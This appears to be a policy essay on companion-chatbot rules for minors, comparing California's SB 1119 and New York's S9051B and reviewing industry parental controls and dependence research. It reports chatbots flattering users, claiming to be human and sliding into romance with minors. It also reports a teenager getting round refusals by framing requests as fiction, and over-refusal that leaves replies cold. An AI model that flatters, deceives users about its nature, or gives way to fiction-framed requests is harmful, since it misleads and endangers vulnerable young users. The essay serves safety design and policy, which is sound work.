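SB 1119 describes a restricted version of a chatbot for minors in unusual detail. Under the text posted at CalMatters, an operator that admits minors must start them with four settings that only a parent may change.

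*Memory is off.* With memory on, a character that kept agreeing with a boy in March that his life was hopeless may continue from there in April. Under the act, only a parent can switch memory on for users under 16. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the operator may keep old conversations for them to reopen, provided it does not build a lasting profile from those conversations. It may even turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to keep memory from weakening the other safeguards. One such control would stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier talk on topics the operator considers risky. The chatbot could then remember that a 16-year-old is revising for a chemistry exam without bringing up what she said in the spring about skipping meals.

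*Push notifications are off.* This is the simplest of the four changes to implement. A few students will miss a reminder to revise, but the operator also loses its easiest way to draw a child back to a conversation she has managed to leave.

*A single continuous session lasts at most one hour.* The act does not define a session, so operators will have to decide how long a break must be to start a new one. If closing and reopening the app is enough, users can continue right away, and the limit is little more than a reminder.

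*Total use is at most two hours a day.* The cap covers all of an operator's companion chatbots combined, so a child can't get two more hours by switching characters. She could still chat for six hours a day by using three apps from different companies. Time limits may or may not reduce dependence, but they do limit the heaviest use of any one product.

The act makes no exception to the time limits for a child in distress. If a boy starts to describe suicidal thoughts 58 minutes into a session, a crude timer would end the chat two minutes later. The team should test this case before release and make sure the route to a crisis line stays open after the chat ends.

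Only a parent who has linked an account to the child's can change any of the four settings. Parents must also be able to cut off access completely for a child under 16, though the act does not require that control for older teenagers. Emancipated minors are legally independent of their parents, and the act does not count those parents as parents, so apparently nobody can change the settings until the user turns 18.

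In their letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups welcomed the choice to restrict access instead of ending it. But they called the defaults overly detailed and said many of the rules lacked clear standards. The letter addressed a March draft, and legislators later tightened some of the wording, for example by tying the privacy and discrimination harms to existing law.

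Nobody knows yet how well this package would protect anyone. The act requires operators to test from 2028 whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, which is useful but does not show that the features prevent harm. The wider research has the same gap. Saha and colleagues found that researchers have built few of the safeguards proposed for young people and evaluated fewer, and that the evaluations often measure technical performance instead of protection from harm.

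### Parental controls at OpenAI, Meta and Google

The large companies' controls developed separately and differ in how much they leave to parents.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off memory, voice and image generation, but cannot read the conversations. Either can end the link, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. At launch, memory stayed on unless a parent turned it off, whereas California's default is off.

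ChatGPT for Teens followed in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to a CTV report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). The product does not depend on a parent doing anything, which is an improvement. Less than two months later, Common Sense Media rated it an unacceptable risk because it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

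Meta has moved towards excluding teenagers from its AI characters. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to block individual characters or switch off private chats with all of them. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, but keep its general assistant available to them. This follows the distinction between a companion and a homework helper, although a teenager can confide in the assistant instead.

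Google began opening its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, through Family Link, its system for parent-managed accounts. Google notifies parents when a child first uses Gemini, and the child keeps access unless a parent switches it off, so overlooking the notice has the same effect as agreeing.

Figures on how many parents use these chatbot controls are hard to find, but few parents use similar controls on Snapchat. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and that about 400,000 of them (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's. If parents use chatbot controls as rarely, protections that a parent has to switch on will reach almost no minors, and the default settings will determine what nearly all of them get. California's approach would still protect these minors, because a child whose parents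 do nothing stays in the strict version. The drawback is that a sensible 17-year-old whose parents never link an account will be stuck there too.

### New York's twelve-hour limit on memory

New York's S9051B is stricter about memory. The State Senate's bill text treats a chatbot's use of information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters as an unsafe feature if the chatbot acquired that information more than twelve hours earlier "or in any previous user session". The limit will apply from 1 January 2027, six months before California's defaults.

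The wording about previous sessions will matter more in practice than the twelve-hour limit, which has attracted the most attention, because few conversations last twelve hours. A girl who closes the app at four o'clock and opens it again at five has probably started a new session, and the chatbot may no longer use what she said about her parents' divorce an hour earlier.

A chatbot that stores a user's secrets can seem to know her better than her friends do, and its operator can use what it has stored to keep her talking.

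But the rule could make a growing danger harder to detect. Suppose a boy writes on Monday that he has stopped sleeping, on Wednesday that his friends would be happier without him, and on Friday that he wants help with a letter to his little brother. Each message could have an innocent explanation, and only the three together would alarm most people. Under New York's text, a chatbot that uses the first two messages when responding to the third appears to be using an unsafe feature, and the act has no exception for safety.

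California's SB 1119 does have a safety exception. Its definition of persistent memory excludes the use of information "necessary to ensure the childs safety", so an operator can switch off memory of the boy's confidences for ordinary conversation and still keep a record that he may be at risk. The same clause lets the chatbot keep user preferences, including educational settings. In New York, a chatbot that remembers from one day to the next that a student is dyslexic may be using health information unlawfully. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York employers' group's objection to an earlier draft, called the memory limit arbitrary and said it would impair accessibility features. The objection was right about accessibility, but the limit stayed in the final text.

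The New York act might allow a separate monitor. It restricts features that use old information during an interaction with the user, so an operator could argue that it doesn't cover software that reviews past sessions and alerts a trained staff member without changing the chatbot's replies, but that reading is uncertain. The attorney general can make rules under the act and could settle the question by stating that operators may carry safety warnings from one session to the next. Until then, an operator should get legal advice before deciding whether to keep such a record. California's version is the better model for other states, provided that an operator can't relabel everything it wants to remember as safety information.

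### What parents, experts and teenagers want

Yu and colleagues' interviews are relevant to this difference between the two states. The researchers collected 253 conversations with Character.AI characters from 11 users aged 13 to 21, then showed excerpts to 26 people: five in a pilot, and eight parents and 13 experts in the main study. Parents tended to judge an exchange dangerous if it contained a single worrying element, such as a mention of suicide or some flirting, whereas the experts looked for repetition over time. Under New York's limit, a chatbot could still detect most of what alarmed the parents, but it would be much harder for it to detect the repetition that alarmed the experts.

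The two groups also disagreed about oversight. Parents wanted notifications about subjects such as sex, drugs and bullying, along with summaries of risky conversations and advice on how to raise them at home. Experts preferred to involve adults only in a crisis and otherwise rely on safeguards aimed at the teenager. They agreed more about the product itself. Participants suggested age ratings like those for films, cards disclosing a character's age and values, and gentle redirection instead of abrupt refusals.

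The study is small, and it counted anyone with a relevant degree or work experience as an expert. It can show what kinds of disagreement exist but not how common each view is among American parents.

Researchers have reported less about what teenagers want. In earlier work that Yu and colleagues describe, parents and teenagers agreed that teenagers need some privacy, but parents thought all digital possessions should be open to monitoring, while teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages. Another study they cite found that 76% of children's reviews of parental-control apps gave one star. Children who are angry about an app are more likely to review it, so the true share who dislike such apps is surely lower. Even so, a team that consults only parents will probably build controls that teenagers try to escape, most easily by opening an account with a false age. The team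 should pay some teenagers to try the restricted version for a few weeks and ask them what would make them leave it.

### Isolated teenagers, broad definitions and unhappy homes

Restrictions may remove a source of help for teenagers who have few others. Lonely children are more likely than other children to discuss their feelings with AI, and some have nobody else to tell. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans for similar reasons and favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

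The objection is strong against excluding minors and much weaker against giving them a restricted version. A child limited to two hours a day still has time to ask what to do about a bully, and SB 1119 lets the chatbot answer. Supporters of exclusion can reply that comfort from a companion chatbot may keep a lonely child from looking for friends. That could be true, but nobody seems to have followed Character.AI's teenagers to find out whether they turned to people, to another chatbot with weaker safeguards, or to nothing. An operator that withdraws from minors could learn a lot by surveying a sample of them three months later, with their parents' consent.

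Business groups also complain that the definitions are too broad. The Business Council pointed out that New York's ban on personal opinions could cover an AI tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer". It worried most about poorer students who use such tools in place of a private tutor. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's legislators removed the worst example, a ban on chatbots using words like "I" and "me", before they passed the bill. The final text still covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, and has no general exception for education. There is a reason to cover so many chatbots, since Adam Raine was using a homework tool. But a law could cover as many and word its prohibitions more narrowly. California's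 list of forbidden behaviour is no shorter than New York's, but it does not ban opinions, and it bans praise only when the praise is excessive for the context.

Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called New York's act "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", although his organization had recommended that minors have no companions at all. The act still lets minors use chatbots, but it in effect bans companions for them, because a chatbot that may not claim a relationship, offer an opinion or remember anything personal is hardly a companion.

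The hardest objection to controls that work through parents is that they depend on the parents being kind and paying attention. A father who hits his 14-year-old daughter can use California's controls to cut off her access to the chatbot she has been asking for advice. Conversation summaries like those parents requested would be worse. Some parents in Yu and colleagues' study worried that companions would contradict their family's beliefs about sexual identity, and such a parent could learn from a weekly summary that their son is gay before he has decided to tell anyone.

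An operator can reduce this danger by letting parents control time, memory and notifications without showing them what the child wrote, and by telling the child exactly what a parent can see. Emergency alerts need separate rules. The operator should also make the strict defaults good enough to use without a linked parent, since some children will have no other safe way to use the product.

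## What the chatbot must never say

What must this chatbot never say, and which of those rules apply only when the user is a minor? An adequate answer is a written list of prohibited statements, with examples of what each entry does and does not prohibit. The list also names the part of the system that enforces each entry and gives a measured failure rate. "The chatbot must not be harmful" is too vague to include, because two careful people could disagree about whether a reply broke it.

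### Writing entries that a tester can check

A usable rule states whom it protects, what would violate it, and what the nearest acceptable reply is. Without an acceptable reply to compare against, testers and filters tend to ban the whole subject. For example, a rule against romance with minors shouldn't stop the chatbot from answering a 14-year-old who asks how to tell a classmate that he likes her.

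The entries below cover the most important kinds of statement, with invented samples:

| The chatbot must never | Applies to | Breaks the rule | Does not break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| encourage suicide or self-harm | everyone | Agreeing that a user's family would be happier without them | "I'm glad you told me. Who could be with you tonight?" |
| flirt or talk sexually | minors | "I think about you all day." | "Lots of people are nervous before they ask someone out." |
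| claim to be human | everyone | "I'm a real person, I promise." | "I'm an AI, so I've never had a sister." |
| claim a professional licence | everyone | "As a licensed therapist, I can treat this." | "A doctor could check that for you." |
| claim feelings or consciousness | minors | "I was so lonely while you were out." | "That sounds like a lonely afternoon." |
| urge secrecy or discourage outside help | everyone | "Let's keep this from your mother." | "Would it be easier to tell your aunt first?" |
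| use guilt or money to keep the relationship going | everyone | "If you cared about me, you'd renew." | "Your subscription ends on Friday." |

The second column is stricter than most laws. All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. Washington also requires operators to stop a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, while several other states require this only for minors. Several of the twelve laws ban chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, as do at least eight separate state laws on mental health chatbots. Colorado's ban also covers posing as a dietitian or an attorney.

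California's and New York's rules on secrecy are written for minors, as is California's rule on money. But it is hard to think of a good reason to let a chatbot tell an adult, "You would renew your subscription if you cared about me." The same reasoning applies to farewell messages that pressure users to stay, which the next section covers.

Romance and claims of feeling are different because some adults pay for them. A man who knows that his simulated girlfriend is a program, and likes to read that she missed him, is not obviously deceived. He may still become dependent on her, but a list of forbidden sentences is a poor way to prevent that.

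### Why praise is harder to test than a claim to be human

Outside a story, "I am a human" is always false when a chatbot writes it, so a tester can mark it as a violation without knowing anything about the user.

"Your poem is wonderful" is much harder to judge. It is ordinary encouragement for a nine-year-old who has just written her first poem, but it could do real damage to a 17-year-old who wants to know whether to leave school and live off his poetry. If the chatbot writes it about every poem, the problem is the pattern, and a tester who reads one reply at a time will miss it.

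Disagreement between graders gives a way to measure the problem. Suppose two people grade the same 100 replies for excessive praise and agree on 70. If each marks 30% of replies as excessive, they would agree on about 58 by chance, since (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.58. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a release threshold were based on such grades, whether a chatbot met it would depend partly on who did the grading.

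A team can replace the vague entry "excessive praise" with narrower ones. For example, the chatbot must never call a user's work the best it has ever read, and if a pupil's answer is wrong, the chatbot must make that clear in its first two sentences. These entries will miss some excessive praise, but graders will mostly agree on them. The team can also submit the same poem twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the comments. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used a similar method in 2023 and found that AI assistants judged a text more favourably when the user claimed to like it.

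### California's fourteen items and New York's twelve

The table below lists the fourteen items in California's SB 1119, as CalMatters posted them, alongside the twelve features in New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the article that S9051B adds to state law. It uses the acts' own numbers and letters.

| Subject | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B |
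|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and similar dangers | (i) Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, alcohol, narcotics or disordered eating, or physical or severe emotional harm to others | (i) Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful use or abuse of drugs or alcohol |
| Sexual material | (iii) Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child; (iv) depicting the child or anyone else in it | (l) Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |
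| Romance | (x) Expressing or simulating romantic interest | No separate item, but (b) covers any personal relationship |
| Humanity and feeling | (vii) Claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human | (a) Suggesting that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions; (g) deceiving minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature |
| Professional roles | (ii) Attempting to diagnose or treat, unless it is a regulated medical device | (b) Implying a professional relationship or a role of authority |
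| A special bond | (xi) Claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship | (b) Implying a personal relationship |
| Secrecy and outside help | (v) Discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult; (xiv) encouraging the child to evade parental controls or hide use | (j) Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help |
| Staying and returning | (vi) Discouraging breaks or urging frequent return; (xii) encouraging reliance for emotional support | (k) Optimising engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails |
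| Money and advertising | (viii) Seeking gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship; (ix) advertising that breaks the act's rules | No separate item |
| Praise | (xiii) Excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context | (d) Flattery or sycophancy, with no threshold |
| Opinions and appeals | None | (c) Output framed as its personal opinion or as an emotional appeal |
| Questions about feelings | None | (e) Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions, beyond a direct response |
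| Memory | A default setting, not a listed item | (f) Using health or personal information from over twelve hours ago or an earlier session |
| Later additions | None | (h) Other features that simulate companionship, once the attorney general names them |

The two states agree on the worst things a chatbot could write to a child, but California is more specific about money, advertising and medical advice. For example, a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old in California "that rash is eczema" has probably tried to diagnose him, while one that lists the usual causes of a rash and suggests seeing a pharmacist probably has not.

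New York goes further in restricting everyday conversation, and its ban on opinions shows how hard such speech is to restrict. A tutoring company could comply by replacing "I think your second paragraph is stronger", which is framed as a personal opinion, with "Your second paragraph is stronger because it gives an example", which makes the same judgement. This makes the ban less of a burden than its critics fear, but also less useful. A chatbot could tell a lonely girl, as a statement of fact, that her friends do not deserve her without breaking the ban on opinions.

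The rule on questions about feelings is harder to work around. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) claimed that an earlier draft would cover "How can I help you today?" That is a stretch, because the question isn't about emotion. The Council's other example, a check-in tool that asks "How are you feeling?", is fair. If a girl writes that she has been crying, the chatbot can presumably ask why, because that responds directly to her message. But if she asks for help with an essay at three in the morning for the fourth night in a row, the chatbot might not be allowed to ask whether she is all right.

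The acts also differ in how often a chatbot may produce prohibited output. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour, so one bad reply does not automatically break the law. New York's definition covers a feature that generates such output "at any point" in an interaction. Connecticut, according to Tobey and colleagues, forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

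Language models vary their replies, so no operator can guarantee that one will never produce a given sentence. In practice, "never" has to mean a very low measured rate, and the section on testing explains how many conversations it takes to establish one. Connecticut's wording fits badly with this standard, because a team that tests thoroughly will find some rare failure, and its records will then show that the failure was foreseeable. Courts may well read the provision more narrowly, but a legislature should not write a law that leaves a company better off for not testing.

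### Meta's content standards

A list of rules can be specific and full of examples but still be wrong. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (Reuters, 14 August 2025) revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

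Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters report carried by Global News. One sample of acceptable output called a shirtless eight-year-old's body a masterpiece. The standards did prohibit a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

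Testers could easily have checked Meta's chatbots against this document, and a chatbot that flirted with children would have passed. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said already prohibited sexualising children. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. If his account of the policies is right, Meta had a general policy that banned the behaviour and worked examples that allowed it, and contractors who grade thousands of replies probably follow the examples.

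Another of Meta's rules barred definitive legal, medical or financial advice with language such as "I recommend". That phrase is easy to search for, but a search would miss "the best thing to do is stop taking the tablets", which is the same kind of advice.

The approval process also failed, since several departments had signed off on the document. An easy extra check would be to show the "acceptable" examples, without the surrounding policy, to a few people who work with children and didn't help write them.

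Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, but declined to release the revised document. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and described new limits on conversations with teenagers as "interim changes". Business Insider then obtained the contractors' new guidelines. Engadget's summary, *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, says they bar romantic role-play if the user is a minor or if a user of any age asks the chatbot to play a minor. Chatbots may still discuss abuse, as long as they do not enable or encourage it. This is a much better entry because it covers the character's age as well as the user's, and allows discussion of a subject that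 an abused child may need to raise.

*Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, October 2025) announced that Meta's chatbots should not give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film suitable for ages 13 and up. Teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta later added that the American film industry's ratings body had neither helped with its settings nor endorsed them.

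Film ratings are easy for parents to understand, but they don't work well for conversations because a chatbot can involve the user in ways a film can't. For example, a rating that allows 13-year-olds to watch two characters fall in love doesn't cover a chatbot telling a 13-year-old girl that it has fallen in love with her.

Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters three months later. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered restrictions on Meta's chatbots as part of a wider child-safety ruling. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reported that the company planned to appeal and had no deadline for making the changes.

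### How an operator enforces the list

Developers start enforcing the list during training. They or their contractors compare pairs of replies and mark the one that better follows the rules, and the model is then trained to produce more replies like it. These graders use the list as their instructions, which is why the errors in Meta's standards mattered so much.

Training makes a forbidden sentence less likely but doesn't rule it out. It fails in situations unlike the training examples and when it conflicts with another goal. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed the use of their thumbs-up ratings in training. An operator that rents its model usually has little control over the training and can only test the result.

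The *system prompt* is the quickest layer to change, because an operator can add "never claim to be human" in a minute. But that rule may contradict the character. If the prompt also describes Emma, a 24-year-old nurse from Leeds who never steps out of character, the model has two conflicting instructions when a user asks Emma whether she is real, and it may follow either. The operator should specify which one takes priority and expect the rule to weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI's safeguards did, because hundreds of affectionate messages can outweigh one line at the top.

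An *output classifier* lets the operator's software block or replace replies that break a rule. It works even when the character has drifted far from its instructions. But because violations are rare, it can block many more harmless replies than bad ones. Suppose a product sends minors 10 million replies a day, and 1 in 10,000 breaks a rule. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of other replies will stop 950 bad replies a day, miss 50, and block about 50,000 harmless ones. About 98% of the replies it blocks will be harmless.

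The operator can reduce these false alarms by sending flagged replies to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them immediately. But many products show a reply word by word as the model writes it. If the check runs after the text appears, a child may read half of a forbidden sentence before the product removes it.

On platforms where users write the characters, the operator also needs *character review*. It can screen each name, picture, description and opening line before publication and have staff read the most popular characters. The BBC reported that a user-made Character.AI character called Psychologist had received 78 million messages by January 2024, so checking a short list of popular characters would cover a large share of the risk. But creators can get around the review by editing a character after approval or by replacing "psychologist" with "a wise listener who has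 helped thousands of patients". A character with a harmless description can also behave badly two hundred messages into a conversation.

The operator's model wrote the reply, even though a user created the character, so the operator can't simply blame that user. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it.

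Several layers of protection are safer than one, but usually by less than you would get from multiplying their failure rates. If a model breaks a rule in 1 of 100 difficult conversations and the classifier misses 1 in 10 violations, a violation would get past both in 1 of 1,000 difficult conversations, provided their failures were independent. But framing a conversation as fiction often causes both to fail.

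### Role-play

A user asks a chatbot to play a retired ship's captain, and the captain says he spent forty years at sea and misses his wife. The chatbot has literally claimed to be human and to have feelings, but few people would call this deception. A filter that blocked such claims would ruin a harmless game, yet exempting all fiction would let through anything a user called a story.

A workable rule for adults is that a chatbot playing a captain may talk about his wife, but must drop the character and answer truthfully if the user sincerely asks whether a real person is typing. Sincerity can be hard to judge, because "Are you real?" may be a line in the story or may come from someone who has started to wonder. The chatbot should step out of character whenever there is doubt, since an unnecessary interruption lasts a few seconds, while a wrong answer to a sincere question can deceive someone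 for months.

Some entries should have no exception for fiction. Encouraging a user to hurt himself has the same effect whichever character does it. According to the Raines' complaint, Adam got around ChatGPT's refusals by presenting his requests as material for a story. The rule on romance with minors should also apply in stories, because otherwise any teenager could get around it by proposing one. The list should still settle borderline cases, such as whether the chatbot may read Romeo's lines for a 15-year-old rehearsing Juliet.

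California bans a claim that "the companion chatbot" is human, which leaves room to argue that a captain's remarks are the character's, not the chatbot's. New York's first item closes that gap by covering output suggesting that the chatbot is a real "or fictional" character who is human or alive. A history app that lets pupils interview Abraham Lincoln appears to break this rule. The app could switch to narration, as in "Lincoln told his cabinet that he had made up his mind", which doesn't suggest that the chatbot is Lincoln. Pupils may find narration duller, but they would learn the same history.

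California bars a chatbot from claiming to be conscious but does not require it to deny being conscious, so "people disagree about that, and I can't settle it" should be acceptable. New York's item on deception treats the chatbot as non-sentient. Until the attorney general clarifies the rule, the safer answer to a minor in New York is that the chatbot is a computer program and does not have feelings as people do.

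### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Operators must also make some statements. California's SB 243, as the Legislature passed it, requires them to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. They must always disclose this to users they know are minors. In a continuing conversation, they must also remind those users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. New York's 2025 companion law requires its AI notice at the same interval, for adults as well as minors.

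SB 1119 deletes California's three-hour reminder rule for minors. From July 2027, it requires operators to give a notice in language suited to a child and repeat it "periodically during extended interactions". The change makes sense, because a child limited to two hours a day would never reach the third hour. But the act does not appear to delay the deletion until July, so the old rule may lapse in January, six months before the new one applies. Operators should keep the three-hour reminders running until July.

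The operator's software should display the notice that the chatbot is an AI, rather than rely on the model, which may omit it or word it so affectionately that users don't take it seriously. The list of prohibited statements should also include anything that contradicts the notice, such as "ignore that, you know I'm real."

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that it helps to repeatedly remind users they are talking to a program. In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, they argued that most people who seek out a companion chatbot already know this, and that many confide in it because a program will not mock them or gossip about them. Reminders may therefore encourage them to confide more and become more attached. Reminders may also hurt very isolated users by repeating that their one source of comfort is not a person.

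Defenders of disclosure can reply that not every user knows they are talking to a chatbot. Characters allegedly posed as real people to Sewell Setzer, and a 13-year-old chatting at midnight may be less sure than an adult answering a survey. People are also entitled to the truth about what they are talking to, even when it is unwelcome. The case against reminders rests mostly on indirect evidence about why people confide in chatbots, not on trials that gave reminders to only some lonely users.

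The objection is much stronger against the tenth reminder than against the first. Operators can also time reminders better, because the law sets only a maximum gap between them. An operator can show the reminder at a lull after two and a half hours instead of interrupting a user who is describing her father's funeral. A large operator could compare several wordings and publish how lonely users responded, which would help settle the question.

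### Whether a long list makes the chatbot cold

A girl tells the chatbot that her dog died this morning. A kind friend might say "I'm so sorry", tell her that she had looked after him well, and ask how she is coping. A nervous compliance team in New York could object to the first as a claim of human emotion, the second as flattery, and the third as an emotional question that goes beyond her message. If the team trains the chatbot to avoid every risk, it may reply with two sentences about the lifespan of dogs and a link. The harm would be worse if she had come to say that she was thinking of hurting herself and took the stiff reply as a sign that nobody wanted to listen.

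Supporters of the New York law would accept some of this. Governor Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", LaCasse reported, and a chatbot that stops pretending will seem less warm. The state branch of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, which also backed the bill, said that AI tools cannot replace mental health care but that some can help when people use them responsibly (quoted in New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*).

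A chatbot can obey most of the entries and still be kind. It can comfort a grieving child without claiming to love her, asking for money or telling her to keep quiet. "Losing a dog you grew up with is really hard. Is anyone at home with you?" would be safe under California's list and probably under New York's. The few vague entries, on flattery, opinions and emotional questions, are the problem, because an operator that can't tell what they prohibit will also block replies they allow.

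A team can test for cold replies as well as harmful ones. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, to find models that refuse too much. A companion chatbot needs a similar test made of sad, embarrassing and awkward messages that break no rule. Graders would check whether each reply answered the user and acknowledged what had happened to her. Before release, the operator should set maximum rates for both needless refusals and prohibited statements, so that nobody can meet one limit by exceeding the other.

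## Whether the product makes users dependent

Does this chatbot make people dependent on it, and how would the operator find out? An adequate answer includes results from a trial that ran for several weeks with a comparison group, figures on the heaviest users, and a count of the different ways the chatbot replies when someone tries to leave. It also lists every way the operator earns more when people stay longer, and includes a plan for when the companion changes or shuts down.

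### Heavy use, attachment and emotional dependence

A novelist who spends five hours a day working on her plot with a chatbot is a heavy user, but she may stop easily when she finishes the book. A widower who chats for fifteen minutes each evening, and would be sad to lose the habit, is attached. A student who keeps meaning to log off, sleeps four hours a night and no longer answers his friends is emotionally dependent. The chatbot is harming the student, but it may not be harming the novelist or the widower.

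| | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A lot of time or many messages | Minutes, messages and sessions per day, taken from logs |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with the chatbot | Ratings of sadness at parting, of feeling understood and of willingness to confide |
| Emotional dependence | Reliance that is hard to reduce and harms sleep, work, school or relationships | Questionnaires about lost control, lost sleep, and neglected work or friends |

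Usage logs can't show that the student is dependent, because the novelist may spend more time using the chatbot than he does. Researchers therefore use questionnaires such as the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose eleven statements draw on older scales for internet and gaming addiction. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), the scale covers preoccupation with ChatGPT, trouble controlling use, lost sleep, hiding the habit from others, and turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

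Suh and her co-authors gave an adapted version of the questionnaire to 114 adults a year after asking them why they used AI. People with stronger motives of any kind, even purely practical ones, tended to score higher. Using AI to manage feelings explained much more of that link than frequency of use did. Loneliness at the start did not reliably predict a high score. The sample is small, and part of the result comes from the questionnaire itself, which counts turning to a chatbot for relief from anxiety as a symptom. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge dependence by minutes of use alone.

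Attachment is easier to measure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked participants every week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. At the end of the study, they offered participants an optional goodbye, which took a little time. After a month of chats, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their average sadness score was 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who left without saying goodbye.

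### How a product can make people dependent

Companies train chatbots using human ratings, which reward replies that people like as well as replies that follow the rules. If people like being agreed with, the model learns to agree. This is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests, and it can develop without anyone at the company intending it.

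People seem to like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people chat with unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging version were more likely to praise its objectivity.

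People's preference for a warm chatbot also weakens as they keep using it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than distant ones in the first session, on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that trains on reactions to single conversations will therefore make its chatbot warmer than its regular users would want.

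Persistent memory could deepen attachment because a user who leaves has to explain her life again to somebody else. The trial evidence for this is weak. Kirk and colleagues let the chatbot draw on earlier conversations for a randomly chosen group of participants. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most outcomes. It did move them about 3 points closer to seeing the chatbot as a friend. A month of short chats can't show the effect of three years of shared history. Still, the laws that restrict memory for minors rest more on a plausible theory than on experiments.

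Notifications encourage dependence more simply. A message such as "Emma is thinking about you" can bring back a user who had put the phone down, and each return makes the next one more likely. Trials of notifications from companion chatbots are hard to find, but any operator could run one by turning notifications off for a random half of its adult users for a month.

How a company earns money affects its incentive to make users dependent. An app that sells advertising earns more the longer people use it. An app that charges a flat monthly fee may profit most from customers who pay and hardly chat, because each reply costs money to compute. But it mainly needs people to renew, so it still has a reason to make leaving painful.

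The team should look at how the company chooses between versions of the chatbot. If it tests two versions and always keeps the one with longer chats, the chatbot will end up with more flattery, memory and notifications, even if nobody proposes making users dependent.

### What the month-long trials found

The best-known trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The trial followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. It randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

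None of the assignments had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in, but the trial didn't randomise how much people used it, so this doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

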